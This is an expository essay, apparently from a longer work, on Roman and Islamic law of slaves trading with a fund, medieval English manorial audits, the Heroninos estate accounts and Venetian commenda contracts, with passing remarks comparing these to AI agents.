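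The jurists disagreed about debts that the master had guaranteed but not yet paid. If he had guaranteed the slave's debts for 1,000, Julian let him deduct that sum from the fund at once. Marcellus preferred that the master pay it to the creditor who was suing, provided that the creditor gave security to return it if the master later had to honour the guarantee. The creditor would keep the interest earned in the meantime.

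All this assumes that somebody knew the figures, and Aubert argues that often only the slave did. The master might have a rough idea, and an outsider depended on account books, which the law does not seem to have required anyone to keep. Aubert compares the case of Epikrates, an Athenian of the fourth century BC who bought a perfume business run by a slave called Midas and took some weeks to discover how heavily it was in debt. Aubert concludes that the action on the peculium was hard to use and perhaps marginal in practice.

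The difficulty was real, but this conclusion may go too far. In Zwalve's account of Callistus's dispute, the owner relied on the cap in 222, so owners still thought it worth pleading some three centuries after Tubero. Gamauf thinks the fund mattered a good deal to the Roman economy because it let masters send slaves to trade overseas without risking unpredictable losses. Neither scholar can say how often creditors sued. Aubert acknowledges that although many accounts survive on papyri and wooden tablets, nobody has yet identified any that show how a slave's fund fitted into his master's books.

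### Gains the master could not keep

With the cap alone, a master could have fed his household on grain his slave had bought on credit, then told the seller the fund was empty. Roman law prevented this with a separate claim, called *in rem verso*, for whatever the slave had spent for the master's benefit. If the grain had cost 800 sesterces and the slave owed his master nothing, the seller could recover all 800.

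Ulpian's test was whether a free agent who had spent the money as the slave did could have recovered it from the master. Food and clothing for the household met this test if the slave had kept to what the master normally provided, and so did payment of the master's own debts. Decorative stucco on the master's house met it only if he had agreed to it, because he should not have to pay for something he would not have bought. If he had not agreed, he still had to let the creditor remove the decorations if this could be done without harming the house.

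If the slave bought something the master needed, the master owed the full price, but if the purchase was unnecessary, he owed only what it was worth. For land, Gaius allowed the creditor to claim the lower of the price and the value. If the slave bought a field for 1,000 sesterces, the creditor could claim 700 if it was worth 700, and 1,000 if it was worth 1,300.

Gamauf describes this as a claim for a gain that the master still had, but in several of Ulpian's examples the master owed even after the gain was lost. He still owed for grain that burned after the slave had put it in his granary, and for repairs to a building that later collapsed. It was enough that the slave had used the goods or money for the master's affairs.

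The lender had to make sure that the money was spent on the master's business. If a slave borrowed money, said it was for his master and then kept it, the master owed nothing on this ground. Ulpian did not want the master to suffer for the lender's credulity. A lender to a ship's captain was better protected. But if the slave honestly borrowed for his master's business and lost the money through no fault of his own, Africanus let the lender recover it.

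Two creditors could have a claim over the same purchase. In one case, a slave borrowed money to buy clothes for the household, bought them on credit, and lost the money before paying for them. Ulpian thought the master was liable to both the lender and the seller, since each had meant to supply the household. Gaius thought it unjust to make the master pay twice and favored whichever creditor had acted first.

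This claim was reduced by whatever the slave already owed his master. Ulpian gave the example of a slave who owed his master thirty gold pieces, borrowed forty and spent them on the household. The lender could claim only ten, because the other thirty had given the master what he was owed. In the oil shop, if the master's debt of 500 was for grain the slave had bought on credit for the household, the grain seller could not claim the 500 separately, because the slave owed the master 2,500. The 500 still counted as part of the fund, but the first creditor to obtain judgment could take it.

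According to Ulpian, creditors could use this claim if a slave spent money from the fund on the master's business. They could not use it if the master simply took the fund away or accepted a gift from it, and they had to show that he had meant to cheat them. Gamauf goes further than Ulpian, arguing that a master could not escape his creditors by draining the fund because they could use this claim to recover whatever he had taken.

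Alfenus, a jurist of the late Republic, reported a case in which a creditor had to rely on both claims. A master had leased a farm to his slave and given him oxen. The oxen were unsuitable, so the master told him to sell them and use the money to buy others. The slave sold them and bought new ones, but he did not pay the seller and then became insolvent. The seller sued, arguing that the master now had the new oxen. Once the judge had deducted what the slave owed his master, there might be nothing left in the fund. The new oxen had benefited the master, but he had given up the price of the old ones to get them, so he owed only the difference. If the old oxen had fetched 800 sesterces and the new ones were worth 1,000, the seller could recover 200 on this ground, and the master would keep the oxen.

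## What creditors and victims got when the fund fell short

A master who knew his slave was using the fund to trade had to share the trading stock with the suppliers instead of deducting his own claim first. Ulpian thought this rule very useful because it ranked the master equally with outside creditors.

### When the master knew of the trade

According to Petrucci, the master divided the stock himself. If he did so dishonestly, a creditor who received too little could sue him using the *actio tributoria* (action for distribution).

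Suppose the oil shop's fund is only stock worth 5,000 sesterces. The slave owes 6,000 to an oil merchant, 4,000 to a potter and 2,500 to his master. The claims total 12,500, so each creditor receives 40 per cent of what he is owed. Under the action on the peculium, the master would take his 2,500 first, and the first supplier to win judgment would take the rest.

| Creditor | Claim | Proportional division | Action on the peculium, oil merchant wins first | Action on the peculium, potter wins first |
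|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil merchant | 6,000 | 2,400 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Potter | 4,000 | 1,600 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Master | 2,500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

The division gives the two suppliers 4,000 between them instead of 2,500, and the master loses 1,500 because he knew of the trading. The suppliers also no longer have to race each other to court. The oil merchant could have gained 100 by getting there first, but he would have received nothing if he had lost.

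Creditors who shared in a division had to give security that they would refund part of what they received if another creditor came forward. If a carter then claimed 2,500, the stock would cover only a third of the debts, and the oil merchant would have to give back 400. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci argue that this rule discouraged creditors from forcing a business to close early for fear of claiming too late. A creditor who had taken a pledge was paid before everyone else, including the master.

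The action on the peculium was sometimes a better choice than the action for distribution. Gaius pointed out that the action for distribution reached only the stock and what the slave had received for it, and that a slave might trade with a third of his fund or even less. If the slave in the oil shop also had a field worth 8,000, the action on the peculium would reach both the field and the stock. After the master's deduction, 10,500 would be left, enough to pay both suppliers in full. To choose well, a supplier needed to know what else the slave had and how much he owed his master.

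If a slave ran more than one business, Ulpian held that the creditors of each shared only that business's stock, because they had given credit to the stock rather than to the slave. If all the creditors shared all the stock, he reasoned, some would escape a loss at the expense of others. His examples were a slave who sold both cloaks and linen, and another who had one shop at Bucinum and a second across the Tiber.

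The word for stock, *merx*, strictly covered only goods for sale. On that reading the rule left out cloth cleaners, tailors and weavers, and Ulpian excluded slave dealers too. Sextus Pedius, an earlier jurist, wanted to extend the rule to every kind of business.

### What counted as knowledge

A master who knew of his slave's trade and did not object had to share the fund with the other creditors, even if he had never approved the trade. If two people owned the slave and only one knew, the other could still deduct his claim in full. Pomponius applied the same test to a slave who had a sub-slave under him. If the master knew of the sub-slave's trade but the slave did not, the master had to share, while the sub-slave's debt to the slave was still deducted in full. If only the slave knew, the master kept his deduction, but the debt to the slave no longer reduced what creditors could reach.

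Paul also made liability depend on whether the master knew when a slave used his fund to operate a ship without the master's consent. A master who knew faced an action modelled on the action for distribution, and one who did not know faced only the action on the peculium. Ulpian's view is less clear. Petrucci thinks that Ulpian and Pomponius limited the master's debt to the fund in both cases, but many scholars now believe that Ulpian agreed with Paul.

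These rules gave a master some reason not to ask questions. In the oil shop, a master who never checked on the business would keep 2,500, while one who inspected the stock every month would keep 1,000. There was a good argument for this difference, since a master who knew about the business could notice it was failing and collect his own loan before the suppliers found out. But a master who stayed away to protect his claim also made it easier for the slave to steal from him.

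The jurists gave a master who did not know about his slave's business less protection when that business was a bank, because bankers had to produce their accounts for use in lawsuits. The master could swear that he did not have the bank's books. If he had them and failed to produce them, he was liable in full, even though the slave had run the bank from his fund.

### When creditors could have the slave sold

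A Roman master who knew of his slave's trade could share equally with the suppliers. An Islamic master who had permitted his slave to trade would have known of it too, but the Hanafis ranked him behind the suppliers. Akyüz and Hacak explain that trading debts attached first to the slave's capital and earnings. If these were not enough, the debts attached to his person, and the creditors could have him sold. Hanafi jurists regarded the slave himself as part of the business's capital.

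Once a slave's debts equalled or exceeded his earnings, the master could no longer take the earnings. Çatalcalı Ali Efendi, a chief mufti of the Ottoman Empire, confirmed this in a legal opinion. Ibn al-Humam, a fifteenth-century Hanafi jurist, explained why creditors also needed a claim on the slave's person. The slave might have no earnings and might never become free, so without that claim creditors would lose what they were owed.

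Shafi'i jurists made creditors wait for any unpaid balance until the slave was free. They did not let creditors force his sale, reasoning that anyone who dealt with a slave knew and accepted the risk. Maliki and Hanbali jurists held similar views.

Akyüz and Hacak illustrate the Hanafi rule with an invented case. A master gives his slave, who is worth 4,000 dirhams, a capital of 20,000. The slave buys dates for 40,000 from two suppliers, paying half in cash and promising each another 10,000 later. On the journey thieves take some of the dates and the rest spoil. The suppliers go to court, have the slave sold, and receive 2,000 each. They cannot recover the remaining 16,000 from the master.

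Roman and Shafi'i law would have divided the same loss differently. A Roman slave did not count as part of his own fund, so once the dates were gone, suppliers who brought the action on the peculium would have recovered nothing. But if the master had appointed the slave to buy dates, the master would have owed the suppliers the full debt.

| Rule | Suppliers recover (of 20,000) | Master loses, including his capital |
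|---|---|---|
| Roman appointed manager | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Hanafi authorised slave | 4,000 | 24,000 |
| Shafi'i authorised slave | 0, unless the slave becomes free and can pay | 20,000 |
| Roman slave with a peculium | 0 | 20,000 |

Akyüz and Hacak suggest that the Hanafi rule encouraged people to trade with slaves, and that outsiders probably avoided them where other schools prevailed. This is plausible, but their main evidence is again the length of the Hanafi treatises. In their own example, the slave's price also gave little security, since it covered only a fifth of the debt. To be safe, a supplier still had to limit his credit to what the slave and his goods would fetch, and nothing stopped the slave from borrowing more elsewhere. Al-Sarakhsi held that even a heavily indebted slave was bound if he acknowledged another debt.

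The table does not show the slave's own loss. A court could sell him to a stranger because thieves had robbed him and his dates had rotted. After the sale, he himself still owed the suppliers 16,000 dirhams, four times his price, and they could demand it if he ever became free. Akyüz and Hacak think that an indebted slave had little chance of freedom and that creditors could almost never collect such debts.

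### When the slave did harm

A supplier could refuse to give a slave credit, but someone whose cart the slave smashed had not chosen to deal with him. Under Roman law the victim could sue the owner, who then had to pay for the damage or hand over the slave, which is known as noxal surrender. Gaius explained that it would be unfair if a slave's wrongdoing cost his owner more than the slave himself.

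The owner could therefore compare the damage with the slave's value. If a slave worth 4,000 sesterces did 1,000 of damage, the owner would normally pay. If the damage came to 10,000, he would do better to surrender the slave, which left the victim 6,000 short.

The choice was harder when one slave had charge of another. Paul discussed a slave who operated a ship and whose own sub-slave worked on it as a sailor. If the sailor damaged something on board, Paul treated the operator as if he were a free man who owned the sailor. The owner of both could surrender the sailor or pay out of the operator's fund. But if the operator had ordered the damage or knowingly allowed it, the victim could claim for the operator's conduct. The owner then risked losing the operator, who was probably worth much more than a sailor.

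Islamic law gave the owner a similar choice. Akyüz and Hacak report that he could pay compensation or give up the slave to satisfy the claim, and that if he gave up the slave he owed nothing more, even if the slave was worth less than the harm. The owner was liable in this way whether or not the slave had permission to trade.

Roman law and the Shafi'i school thus let the slave himself be used to satisfy an injured person's claim, but not an unpaid supplier's. The Shafi'i school refused the supplier because he had accepted the risk, which a stranger injured by the slave had not done. In practice, the owner could settle an injury claim by giving away a human being, who might then belong to the person he had injured.

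### Was this limited liability?

Di Porto thought the joint owners of a slave with a common fund could lose no more than the fund, much like the shareholders of a modern company. Such a slave had advantages over a son. The owners could choose the most capable man they could buy, and he could borrow money freely, whereas a Senate decree restricted loans to sons under their father's power. Di Porto thought the arrangement could work even without a partnership agreement between the owners. His colleague Feliciano Serrao described slaves and sub-slaves with separate funds as groups of firms, which let a master divide his risks among them. Petrucci considers this division of risk beyond doubt, even if some of the people in the chain did not run their own firms.

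Petrucci also reports the main objections. Tiziana Chiusi, a historian of Roman law, argues that modern companies limit liability to raise large amounts of capital, while the Roman texts mostly describe small traders and craftsmen. She adds that these businesses did not last, because a successful slave was more likely to buy his freedom and leave. In her view, the master also lost his protection to the extent that he intervened in the business or profited from it. Alfons Bürge, another historian of Roman law, sees the fund as a way for slaves to manage their own affairs in an economy of small workshops. He argues that if Romans had used it to organise large firms, there should be similar evidence for sons, and he finds none.

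Andreas Fleckner, who has studied how investors pooled capital in antiquity, looked for large businesses run by jointly owned slaves in inscriptions, papyri and literary works and found none. Cicero does not mention them in his speeches either, although he says a good deal about the companies that collected taxes and carried out public works for the state. This absence is good evidence against large firms but weak evidence against small ones, such as two brothers sharing a slave and a shop.

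Chiusi's point about intervention needs qualifying. A master who had appointed the slave to run the shop lost the cap on his liability, but one who merely knew of the trade lost only his priority over the suppliers. In the oil shop, the suppliers could take the stock and reduce what the master recovered on his loan, but they could not take his house. However, a Roman master might have to give up gains from the slave's business even if he had done nothing dishonest, whereas a shareholder normally keeps dividends that the company paid lawfully.

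A different objection concerns the master's own creditors. Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire (2014), in *Incomplete Organizations*, distinguish two protections that a modern company combines. One stops the company's creditors from taking the shareholders' houses and savings. The other gives those creditors first claim on the company's assets, ahead of the shareholders' personal creditors. They argue that the peculium provided the first but apparently not the second.

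Suppose a master has 10,000 sesterces of other property and personal debts of 15,000. His slave has stock worth 5,000 and owes suppliers 10,000, and nobody holds a pledge. If the suppliers had first claim on the stock, they would receive 5,000. If the law did not separate the business from the master, all the creditors would share 15,000 of property against 25,000 of debt, and the suppliers would receive 6,000. On Hansmann and colleagues' reading, the suppliers could not touch the master's other property and still had to share the stock with his personal creditors. If those creditors could count their whole 15,000 against the stock, the suppliers would receive only 2,000. Hansmann and colleagues call this arrangement a sort of "anti-entity" because it left business creditors worse off than no separation would.

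The evidence for this is indirect. From the time of Augustus, a son could have a special fund made up of what he earned as a soldier, and its creditors came ahead of his father's. Hansmann and colleagues infer that creditors of an ordinary fund had no such priority, since otherwise there would have been no need to grant it to creditors of the military fund. Fleckner cautiously agrees, noting that when the treasury seized a father's property for debt, it took a ruling of the emperor Claudius to keep the son's fund separate. Di Porto and an earlier scholar, Siro Solazzi, thought that creditors of ordinary funds had priority too. The inference seems reasonable but not conclusive. A father could not take the military fund away from his son, so jurists had reason to spell out its rules whatever the rules were for other funds.

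Hansmann and colleagues also suggest why Romans might have managed without this priority. With it, a master close to bankruptcy could have moved his property into a slave's fund to keep it from his own creditors. A supplier usually had only one owner's finances to investigate, and the cap protected him from the creditors of the master's other slaves. They add that rich Romans often borrowed to run for office, so their suppliers would have known about the danger. That may be true of a senator's business in Rome, but a potter in a provincial town might have known nothing about the owner's debts.

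Hanafi law came closer to the modern company on this point, because trading debts attached to the slave's earnings and person. Akyüz and Hacak compare this attachment to the priority of a company's creditors. They conclude that trading through an authorised slave was an early form of limited liability, though the slave was not a full legal person separate from his master. They also cite the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a modern council of jurists, which accepted limited companies because people who deal with them know that liability is limited. The Shafi'is had made a similar argument about slaves.

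Both the peculium and the Hanafi rule can fairly be described as limited liability for the master, provided he had not taken on the debts himself. The comparison with a company fits the slave less well, because a company that cannot pay its debts can close, while the authorised slave passed to a new owner and still owed the balance.

### Why slave-run firms stayed small

Critics of Di Porto have treated the small size of these businesses as a sign that they mattered little. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci reply that a business's size and its importance to the economy are separate questions.

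They trace the small size to costly supervision and wary lenders, beginning with the owners. If every owner has to watch every other owner, and each check costs *m*, the total cost for *n* owners is

*n* × (*n* − 1) × *m*

Two owners together spend 2*m*, three spend 6*m*, four spend 12*m* and ten spend 90*m*. At some point another partner's capital is no longer worth the extra supervision. The owners had reason to worry about each other because a creditor could sue any one of them for the whole debt, up to the value of the fund. The owner who paid then had to recover the others' shares from them, and took the loss if they were insolvent.

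The formula probably overstates the problem. Ten owners could have asked one of them to check the accounts for the rest, and the cost would have grown much more slowly. But they would have had to trust him, and Roman bookkeeping made his work hard to check. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci note that there was no double-entry system and no sign of independent auditors. The owners also had no stock market from which to judge how well the business was doing, although prices and sales gave them some idea.

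Adding more slaves caused similar difficulties. A sub-slave could borrow or make contracts without the slave above him knowing. An owner who expanded the business this way had more transactions to supervise and depended on people who might hide their mistakes from him.

Borrowing was the other way to grow, but a lender could not control how much the slave borrowed from others. Although the lender could charge more interest or demand a pledge, the business could afford only so much interest and could not keep pledging the same property. The action for distribution helped lenders by making a master who knew of the trade share the loss, but it did not reveal how many other creditors there were. A small fund could therefore support a large amount of trade only if outsiders were willing to bear much of the risk. The same problem arises with AI agents that have little money of their own.

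Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci do not measure any of these costs, and they leave the best size for a Roman business to empirical research. Another, simpler explanation is that owners would have had little reason to look for partners or large loans, even if both had been easy to find. Hansmann and colleagues point out that one prosperous family could usually finance a typical business by itself, since most lamps, ironware, jewellery and clothing came from small workshops or craftsmen's homes. Even the large brickworks and glassworks seem to have gained more from dividing up the work than from expensive equipment.

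## Accounts and audits of stewards, bailiffs and reeves

Roman owners seem to have managed without independent auditors. By the late thirteenth century, lords of large English estates were sending auditors to question the officials who ran their manors. They began by assuming that an official owed the lord everything he had received, and the official had to show where it had gone. A Roman master's account of the peculium limited what the master owed the slave's creditors, but a reeve was personally liable for the whole of any shortfall.

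### Charge and discharge

Historians call this method charge and discharge. The official first charged himself with any arrears from the previous year, then with rents, court fines and the price of whatever he had sold. After that he listed what he had spent and what he had delivered to the lord, and the auditors discharged him of the items they accepted:

balance owed = arrears + receipts + sums added by the auditors − spending they accepted − money delivered to the lord

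An official's unpaid balance became the first entry in his next account. If he had spent more than he received, he entered the difference among the next year's expenses, as Hopkins explains in *Medieval Morden*, a study of a Surrey manor that belonged to Westminster Abbey.

The back of the roll recorded grain and animals in the same way, but in quantities instead of money. In 1304 the manager of Morden started with five geese, and fifteen more hatched. One went to the Church as tithe, one died, he sold fourteen, and four remained. On the front of the roll he charged himself 2s 4d for the fourteen. Merton Historical Society's *Morden Manorial Account Rolls* points out that a reader can check many cash entries against the back. An official who wanted to hide a sale therefore had to falsify both sides.

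The accounting year usually ran from Michaelmas, 29 September, to the next Michaelmas, so most of the grain in an account came from the harvest before the year began. Officials sometimes also had to present an interim account, and a manager who left during the year usually produced his own.

### Nine months at Morden

William de Arkesdene managed Morden from 30 September 1304 until early July 1305 as a *serviens*, a salaried manager who did the work of a reeve. The table summarises his account, with the auditors' corrections, from the translation in Merton Historical Society's *WAM 27298* (2017). A shilling (s) was worth twelve pence (d), and twenty shillings made a pound.

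| Entry | Amount |
|---|---|
| Arrears from his account for Hampstead | 37s 3¼d |
| Money from the previous manager | 23s 10d |
| Rents | 54s 7½d |
| Grazing, dairy produce and other income | 46s 5¾d |
| Grain sold | 85s 8¼d |
| Livestock sold | 25s 1d |
| Court fines | 6s 7d |
| "Sold at the audit" | 4s 10d |
| **Total charge** | **284s 4¾d** |
| Grain bought | 65s 2½d |
| Wages and fees | 33s 0d |
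| Small purchases and jobs | 30s 10d |
| Ploughs, carts, buildings and mill | 20s 9¼d |
| Threshing and winnowing | 13s 7d |
| Rent paid and visitors' expenses | 7s 2d |
| Money delivered to monks and to the next reeve | 65s 0d |
| **Total discharge** | **235s 6¾d** |
| **Balance owed** | **48s 10d** |

William's cash wage for the period was 10s, and he owed nearly five times that. Without the old debt carried over from Hampstead, he would have owed only 11s 6¾d.

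The auditors had already cut several of his claims. He said he had paid 10d for salt, and they allowed 8d. He said he had paid 2s 6d for twenty hurdles, and they allowed 2s 1d. He also claimed 3d for every nine bushels of wheat threshed, and they allowed 2½d. With similar cuts for other crops and for winnowing, they reduced his claim for this work from 15s 8¾d to 13s 7d. If he had really paid the higher rates, he would have lost 2s 1¾d of his own money.

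The items "sold at the audit" were charges that the auditors added. William had reported that eight ducklings hatched. The auditors changed this to twelve and charged him a penny for each of the other four.

After working out what Arkesdene owed, the auditors reduced it. Brother Reymund, a monk whom the roll calls the bailiff, vouched for the threshing costs, and the auditors restored the whole 2s 1¾d. They also allowed 2s 2d for oats and 3s 6d for straw that the queen's servants had taken. This left 41s 0¼d. With Reymund's agreement they then forgave 7s 0¼d "by grace", apparently to reach a round 34s. They charged the 34s to the next reeve, William atte Rythe, and released Arkesdene. It is not clear whether Arkesdene had given his successor money or goods to cover it. Atte Rythe himself began the year 1306–07 with arrears of 22s 1¼d, according to Merton Historical Society's *WAM 27300* (2017).

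### Tallies, yields and visits

William proved many of his payments with tallies. A tally was a notched stick split in two, with each party keeping half, so that if either changed the amount, the halves would no longer match. He had two tallies for the 26s 8d he delivered to the monks, and he received the allowance for the queen's oats because he had a tally for them.

A tally could prove that grain had left the barn, but not how much should have been there, so clerks compared each harvest with the seed sown. William's wheat harvest was 2½ quarters (20 bushels) short of twice the seed, and he harvested fewer beans than had been sown. Low yields could point to theft, bad farming or bad weather. A note beside the cheese account blamed the poor yield on a great drought, which the auditors could check with anyone in the village. The abbey also gave R. de Weston nine bushels of wheat for supervising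 nine weeks of threshing, when grain was easy to steal.

The *Seneschaucy*, an anonymous treatise on estate officials, gives the fullest description of who should check whom. Staples (2001), in *Seneschaucie*, dates it to the early 1270s and reproduces Elizabeth Lamond's 1890 translation. The steward, or seneschal, was to visit each manor two or three times a year. On his first visit he was to have the fields measured so that he would know how much seed they needed. If a field of 60 acres took two bushels an acre, it needed 120 bushels, or 15 quarters, and a reeve who claimed 20 quarters had to explain the other five.

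The bailiff had to inspect every dead animal before anyone skinned it, because a shepherd who had sold a sheep could produce an old skin and claim the sheep had died. The reeve needed a written warrant to sell grain and most animals. No official could buy the manor's goods himself, since he was supposed to get the best price for them. The bailiff was to receive his wages in money and take nothing from the manor but straw, hay and firewood.

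The treatise also limited the power of each official over the others. The bailiff could not appoint or remove a reeve without the steward, and the steward could not dismiss a bailiff who belonged to the lord's household without the lord's order. The reeve was to serve only a year unless he proved honest and profitable. At the audit the steward had to answer for his own orders like everyone else, because nobody should judge his own conduct. The lord was also to ask other people on the manors about the steward.

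Auditors were to hear each account on the manor, where they could question people and take complaints from free and unfree tenants. The author thought it wrong to punish a reeve for what the bailiff had done, partly because the reeve was "the lord's chattel" and could be expected to know less, while the bailiff was a paid superior.

Walter of Henley's *Husbandry*, written a few years later, was also meant mainly for lawyers and auditors but reached more readers. Staples finds both writers equally determined to stamp out dishonesty among servants. He warns that the *Seneschaucy* describes an ideal estate, that duties varied from place to place and that Lamond worked from corrupt manuscripts. At Morden the separation of duties was certainly less strict. Reymund had ordered the sale of 20 quarters of oats, worth 43s 4d, to the prior of Merton before the king's officers could take them. He then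 appeared at the audit as a witness for the manager whose sales he had directed. He knew more about the manor than the auditors did, but he also had reason to defend his own decisions.

### Prison for arrears

If an official refused to account, his lord could sue to make him do so, using the action of account. The court first decided whether the defendant had to account, and auditors then worked out what he owed. Merchants used the action too. In a plea of 1291 printed by Trans-Lex (1929), Gettus Honesti, a merchant of Lucca, complained that Pelegrin, who had handled his money in England, was wandering about with a large sum and had not accounted for it. Pelegrin denied that he had been Gettus's agent, but a jury of merchants found that he had.

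Chapter 11 of the Statute of Westminster II (1285) gave auditors much stronger powers over servants, bailiffs, chamberlains and all receivers who were bound to account. If the auditors found such a man in arrears, they could have him arrested and sent to the nearest royal gaol on their word alone. The gaoler was to keep him in irons, at the prisoner's own expense, until he had paid his master in full. The chapter is printed in Latin and English in the Maryland State Archives' *Alexander's British statutes in force in Maryland* (1912).

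The prisoner could challenge the finding by claiming that the auditors had charged him with money he never received or had refused reasonable expenses. He first had to find friends who would guarantee to bring him before the Barons of the Exchequer, the judges of the king's financial court. According to the text from the Maryland State Archives, the sheriff then released him to these friends and told the master to appear with the rolls and tallies. The barons, or auditors they chose, went through the account again. If the prisoner still owed money, he went to the Fleet prison in London.

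The new hearing gave him a real chance, because the second set of auditors did not work for his master. But he was imprisoned before anyone outside the estate had looked at the figures, and a man without friends willing to stand surety could not get the hearing at all. If Arkesdene had wanted to contest the 5d the auditors took off his hurdles, it would have been far more practical to persuade Reymund to speak for him than to go to the Exchequer.

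When an official ran away, the court could seize his property to make him appear, then appoint auditors itself. If the sheriff could not find him, he was summoned in county after county until he became an outlaw.

### Fraud, fixed yields and debt

Officials probably did not steal much in the early fourteenth century, according to *Could farm managers in the middle ages be trusted?* (Gasson, 2025). Gasson describes fraud as sporadic and opportunistic, and notes that auditors in effect fined each manager some 10 to 15 times a year for overspending. Undetected fraud is impossible to measure, but he doubts that auditors this strict missed anything major.

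The strictness is good evidence that officials found it hard to pad their expenses, but weaker evidence that they found it hard to collude. In the 1350s Elizabeth de Clare, a great landowner, employed a man to help count the harvest on three manors in Dorset, far from her main residences. He and other officials stole grain worth just over £8, nearly four times his annual wage. The auditors would have been checking the reeve's figures against those of a man who was helping to falsify them. Robert Carpenter, who wrote instructions for embezzlers, recommended concealing the birth of lambs by saying that the ewes were barren, which was also hard to detect.

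Auditors could also be wrong. After plague reached Morden in 1349, the manager said he had paid a shilling (12d) an acre for haymaking because workers were scarce. Hopkins reports that the auditors allowed him only 10d. They had accepted most of the increase from the 6d rate of two years earlier, but they could not easily know the right wage when so many labourers had died. Gasson adds that auditors showed their loyalty and justified their own pay by treating managers as untrustworthy, although they did not profit directly from the fines and changed their minds when shown good evidence.

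The sums they added varied widely. They charged 2s 1d for disallowed items in 1351–52, according to Merton Historical Society's *WAM 27326* (2017), and 55s 10d four years later, according to its *WAM 27333* (2017). The reeve's rent allowance for doing the job was 2s.

Some of these charges may have been agreed in advance rather than imposed as punishment. From the 1340s the Morden auditors regularly charged managers for the difference between the yield they declared and the quantity threshed, and Hopkins suggests that the abbey may have set quotas. Gasson finds that by the later fourteenth century, auditors on some estates used fines to secure a minimum return, on the understanding that the manager could take a share of any surplus. Under this arrangement the lord gave up some profit in good years but had less to supervise.

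William Cuppere, a reeve at the bishop of Winchester's manor of Crawley in Hampshire, made this bargain openly and did badly out of it. Salter (2026) reports in *Risk and Value in Medieval Leases* that Cuppere agreed in 1407–08 to deliver 60 quarters of wheat a year for twelve years, or 50 if the price rose above 6s 8d a quarter. The lower figure protected him somewhat, because wheat was usually expensive after a bad harvest. He made similar promises for barley and oats, and four men stood surety for him. The bishop kept paying for the ploughs and the harvest, and Salter assumes that Cuppere could keep any surplus grain.

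There was seldom likely to be any surplus. Salter compared the quotas with earlier harvests and found that Crawley would have met the wheat quota in 3 of 13 years, the barley quota in 2 of 14 and the oats quota in 1 of 14. The auditors valued each shortfall at market prices and entered it as a sale. If Cuppere was ten quarters short when wheat cost 5s a quarter, he owed another 50s. The arrangement ended after seven years, when he owed £10 8s 6d. Salter says that nobody forced such leases on tenants, so Cuppere may have expected to farm much better once he could keep the extra grain. The quota moved the risk of a poor harvest onto Cuppere. The bishop no longer had to ask whether theft or rain had caused a shortfall, but he still had to collect the debt.

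Other reeves prospered. Salter found that twelve of the first leases on the Winchester estate went to men who shared a name with a former reeve of the same manor. They evidently knew the land and thought they could make money from it, though this doesn't show that they had stolen anything while in office. The reeve in Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales* did steal, and was secretly rich. Luminarium's *Geoffrey Chaucer* explains that no auditor could profit from checking his books or show him to be in arrears. He could also predict from drought and rain what his seed would yield. A real reeve with that skill would have known better than any auditor how low a figure he could safely declare.

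The threat of prison did not always get lords their money. After Westminster Abbey leased out Morden's farmland in 1359, the auditors kept listing debts owed by former leaseholders and rent collectors, some for half a century. The total was nearly £130 by 1469. It had fallen to £80 by 1493–94, but Hopkins thinks the abbey had probably written off old debts rather than collected them.

### Profit or honesty on the Appianus estate

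Arkesdene's balance of 48s 10d was what he owed, not what Morden had earned. His receipts included his old debt from Hampstead, and his expenses included money he had passed on to the monks and the next reeve. If we exclude these items and count the later allowances for oats, straw and threshing as costs, the manor made a cash surplus of about 45s. This figure leaves out the tenants' unpaid work and the grain that fed the ploughmen, because the account put no price on either. Some English landlords did calculate profit, and Norwich Cathedral Priory was doing so for individual manors by the 1260s.

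A Roman estate in Egypt had gone further still in recording costs. Heroninos managed its unit at the village of Theadelphia from 249 to 268, according to Trismegistos, a database of ancient texts. Aurelius Appianus, a wealthy Alexandrian, owned the estate, and later his daughter Diodora did. About 450 papyri from Heroninos's archive were in print by 1991, when the historian Dominic Rathbone published a study of them.

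Bagnall (1993), in a review of Rathbone's book, describes monthly accounts that expressed all costs in money, even when the estate had paid in kind or on credit. The accounts recorded labour in man-days and ox-team days, and gave each unit of the estate a share of central overheads. This was more detail than anyone needed just to catch Heroninos stealing. Rathbone concluded that the estate was trying to control production costs, and that managers at the district capital, Arsinoe, analysed the monthly accounts for efficiency.

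Bagnall accepts the main lines of this argument but points out that almost nothing survives from the office at Arsinoe. Historians can see what Heroninos sent there but have to infer what anyone did with it. Bagnall considers it less clear that the office compared each unit's costs with the value of its produce, as calculating profit would require. The monthly figures would also have helped the office notice if Heroninos claimed too many days' work or sent too little wine. The accounts therefore show a close interest in costs, which would have served either purpose, but they do not prove that anyone calculated Theadelphia's profit. Bagnall also doubts that the estate was typical, even of Egypt.

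## Profit shares, the prospect of freedom, and force

An audit finds a loss only after it has happened, and a merchant in Venice could not have every sale in Greece audited. So principals also tried to make their agents want a good result. They paid free agents out of the profit and let slaves save towards buying their freedom. Slave owners could also use force. Rewards work only on an agent that wants them, and we can't assume an AI agent does.

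### A share of the profit

In August 1073 Giovanni Lissado took £200 from Sevasto Orefice in Venice, added £100 of his own and promised to trade with the whole sum in Thebes. Their contract, which is translated in Macmillan's *Medieval Business*, divided any profit equally. If everything was lost to the sea or enemies, and there was proof of the loss, neither man could claim from the other. If some of the goods survived, the two would share them in proportion to their contributions. Venetians called this arrangement a *collegantia*, and historians call it a two-sided commenda because the agent also supplied capital.

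In the one-sided form, the investor supplied all the capital and the agent usually received a quarter of the profit. Ingo Bedello took silk and paper worth £41 6s from Genoa to Tunis on these terms in October 1163. The owner, Guglielmotto Ciriolo, stipulated that he would pay nothing beyond the original capital, so Ingo apparently had to cover the journey's expenses himself.

Suppose an investor put in £100 and the agent brought back £140. The investor first recovered his £100, then took £30 of the £40 profit, and the agent took the other £10. If the agent brought back only £60, the investor kept all of it and lost £40, and the agent earned nothing for his work.

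If Giovanni had turned the £300 into £420, he and Sevasto would have split the £120 profit equally, receiving £60 each. Giovanni had supplied a third of the capital, so £40 of his share would have been the profit on his own £100. The other £20 would have been pay for his work. It was a quarter of the £80 earned on Sevasto's money, the same rate an agent received in the one-sided form. If he had come home with only £150, Sevasto would have taken £100 and Giovanni £50.

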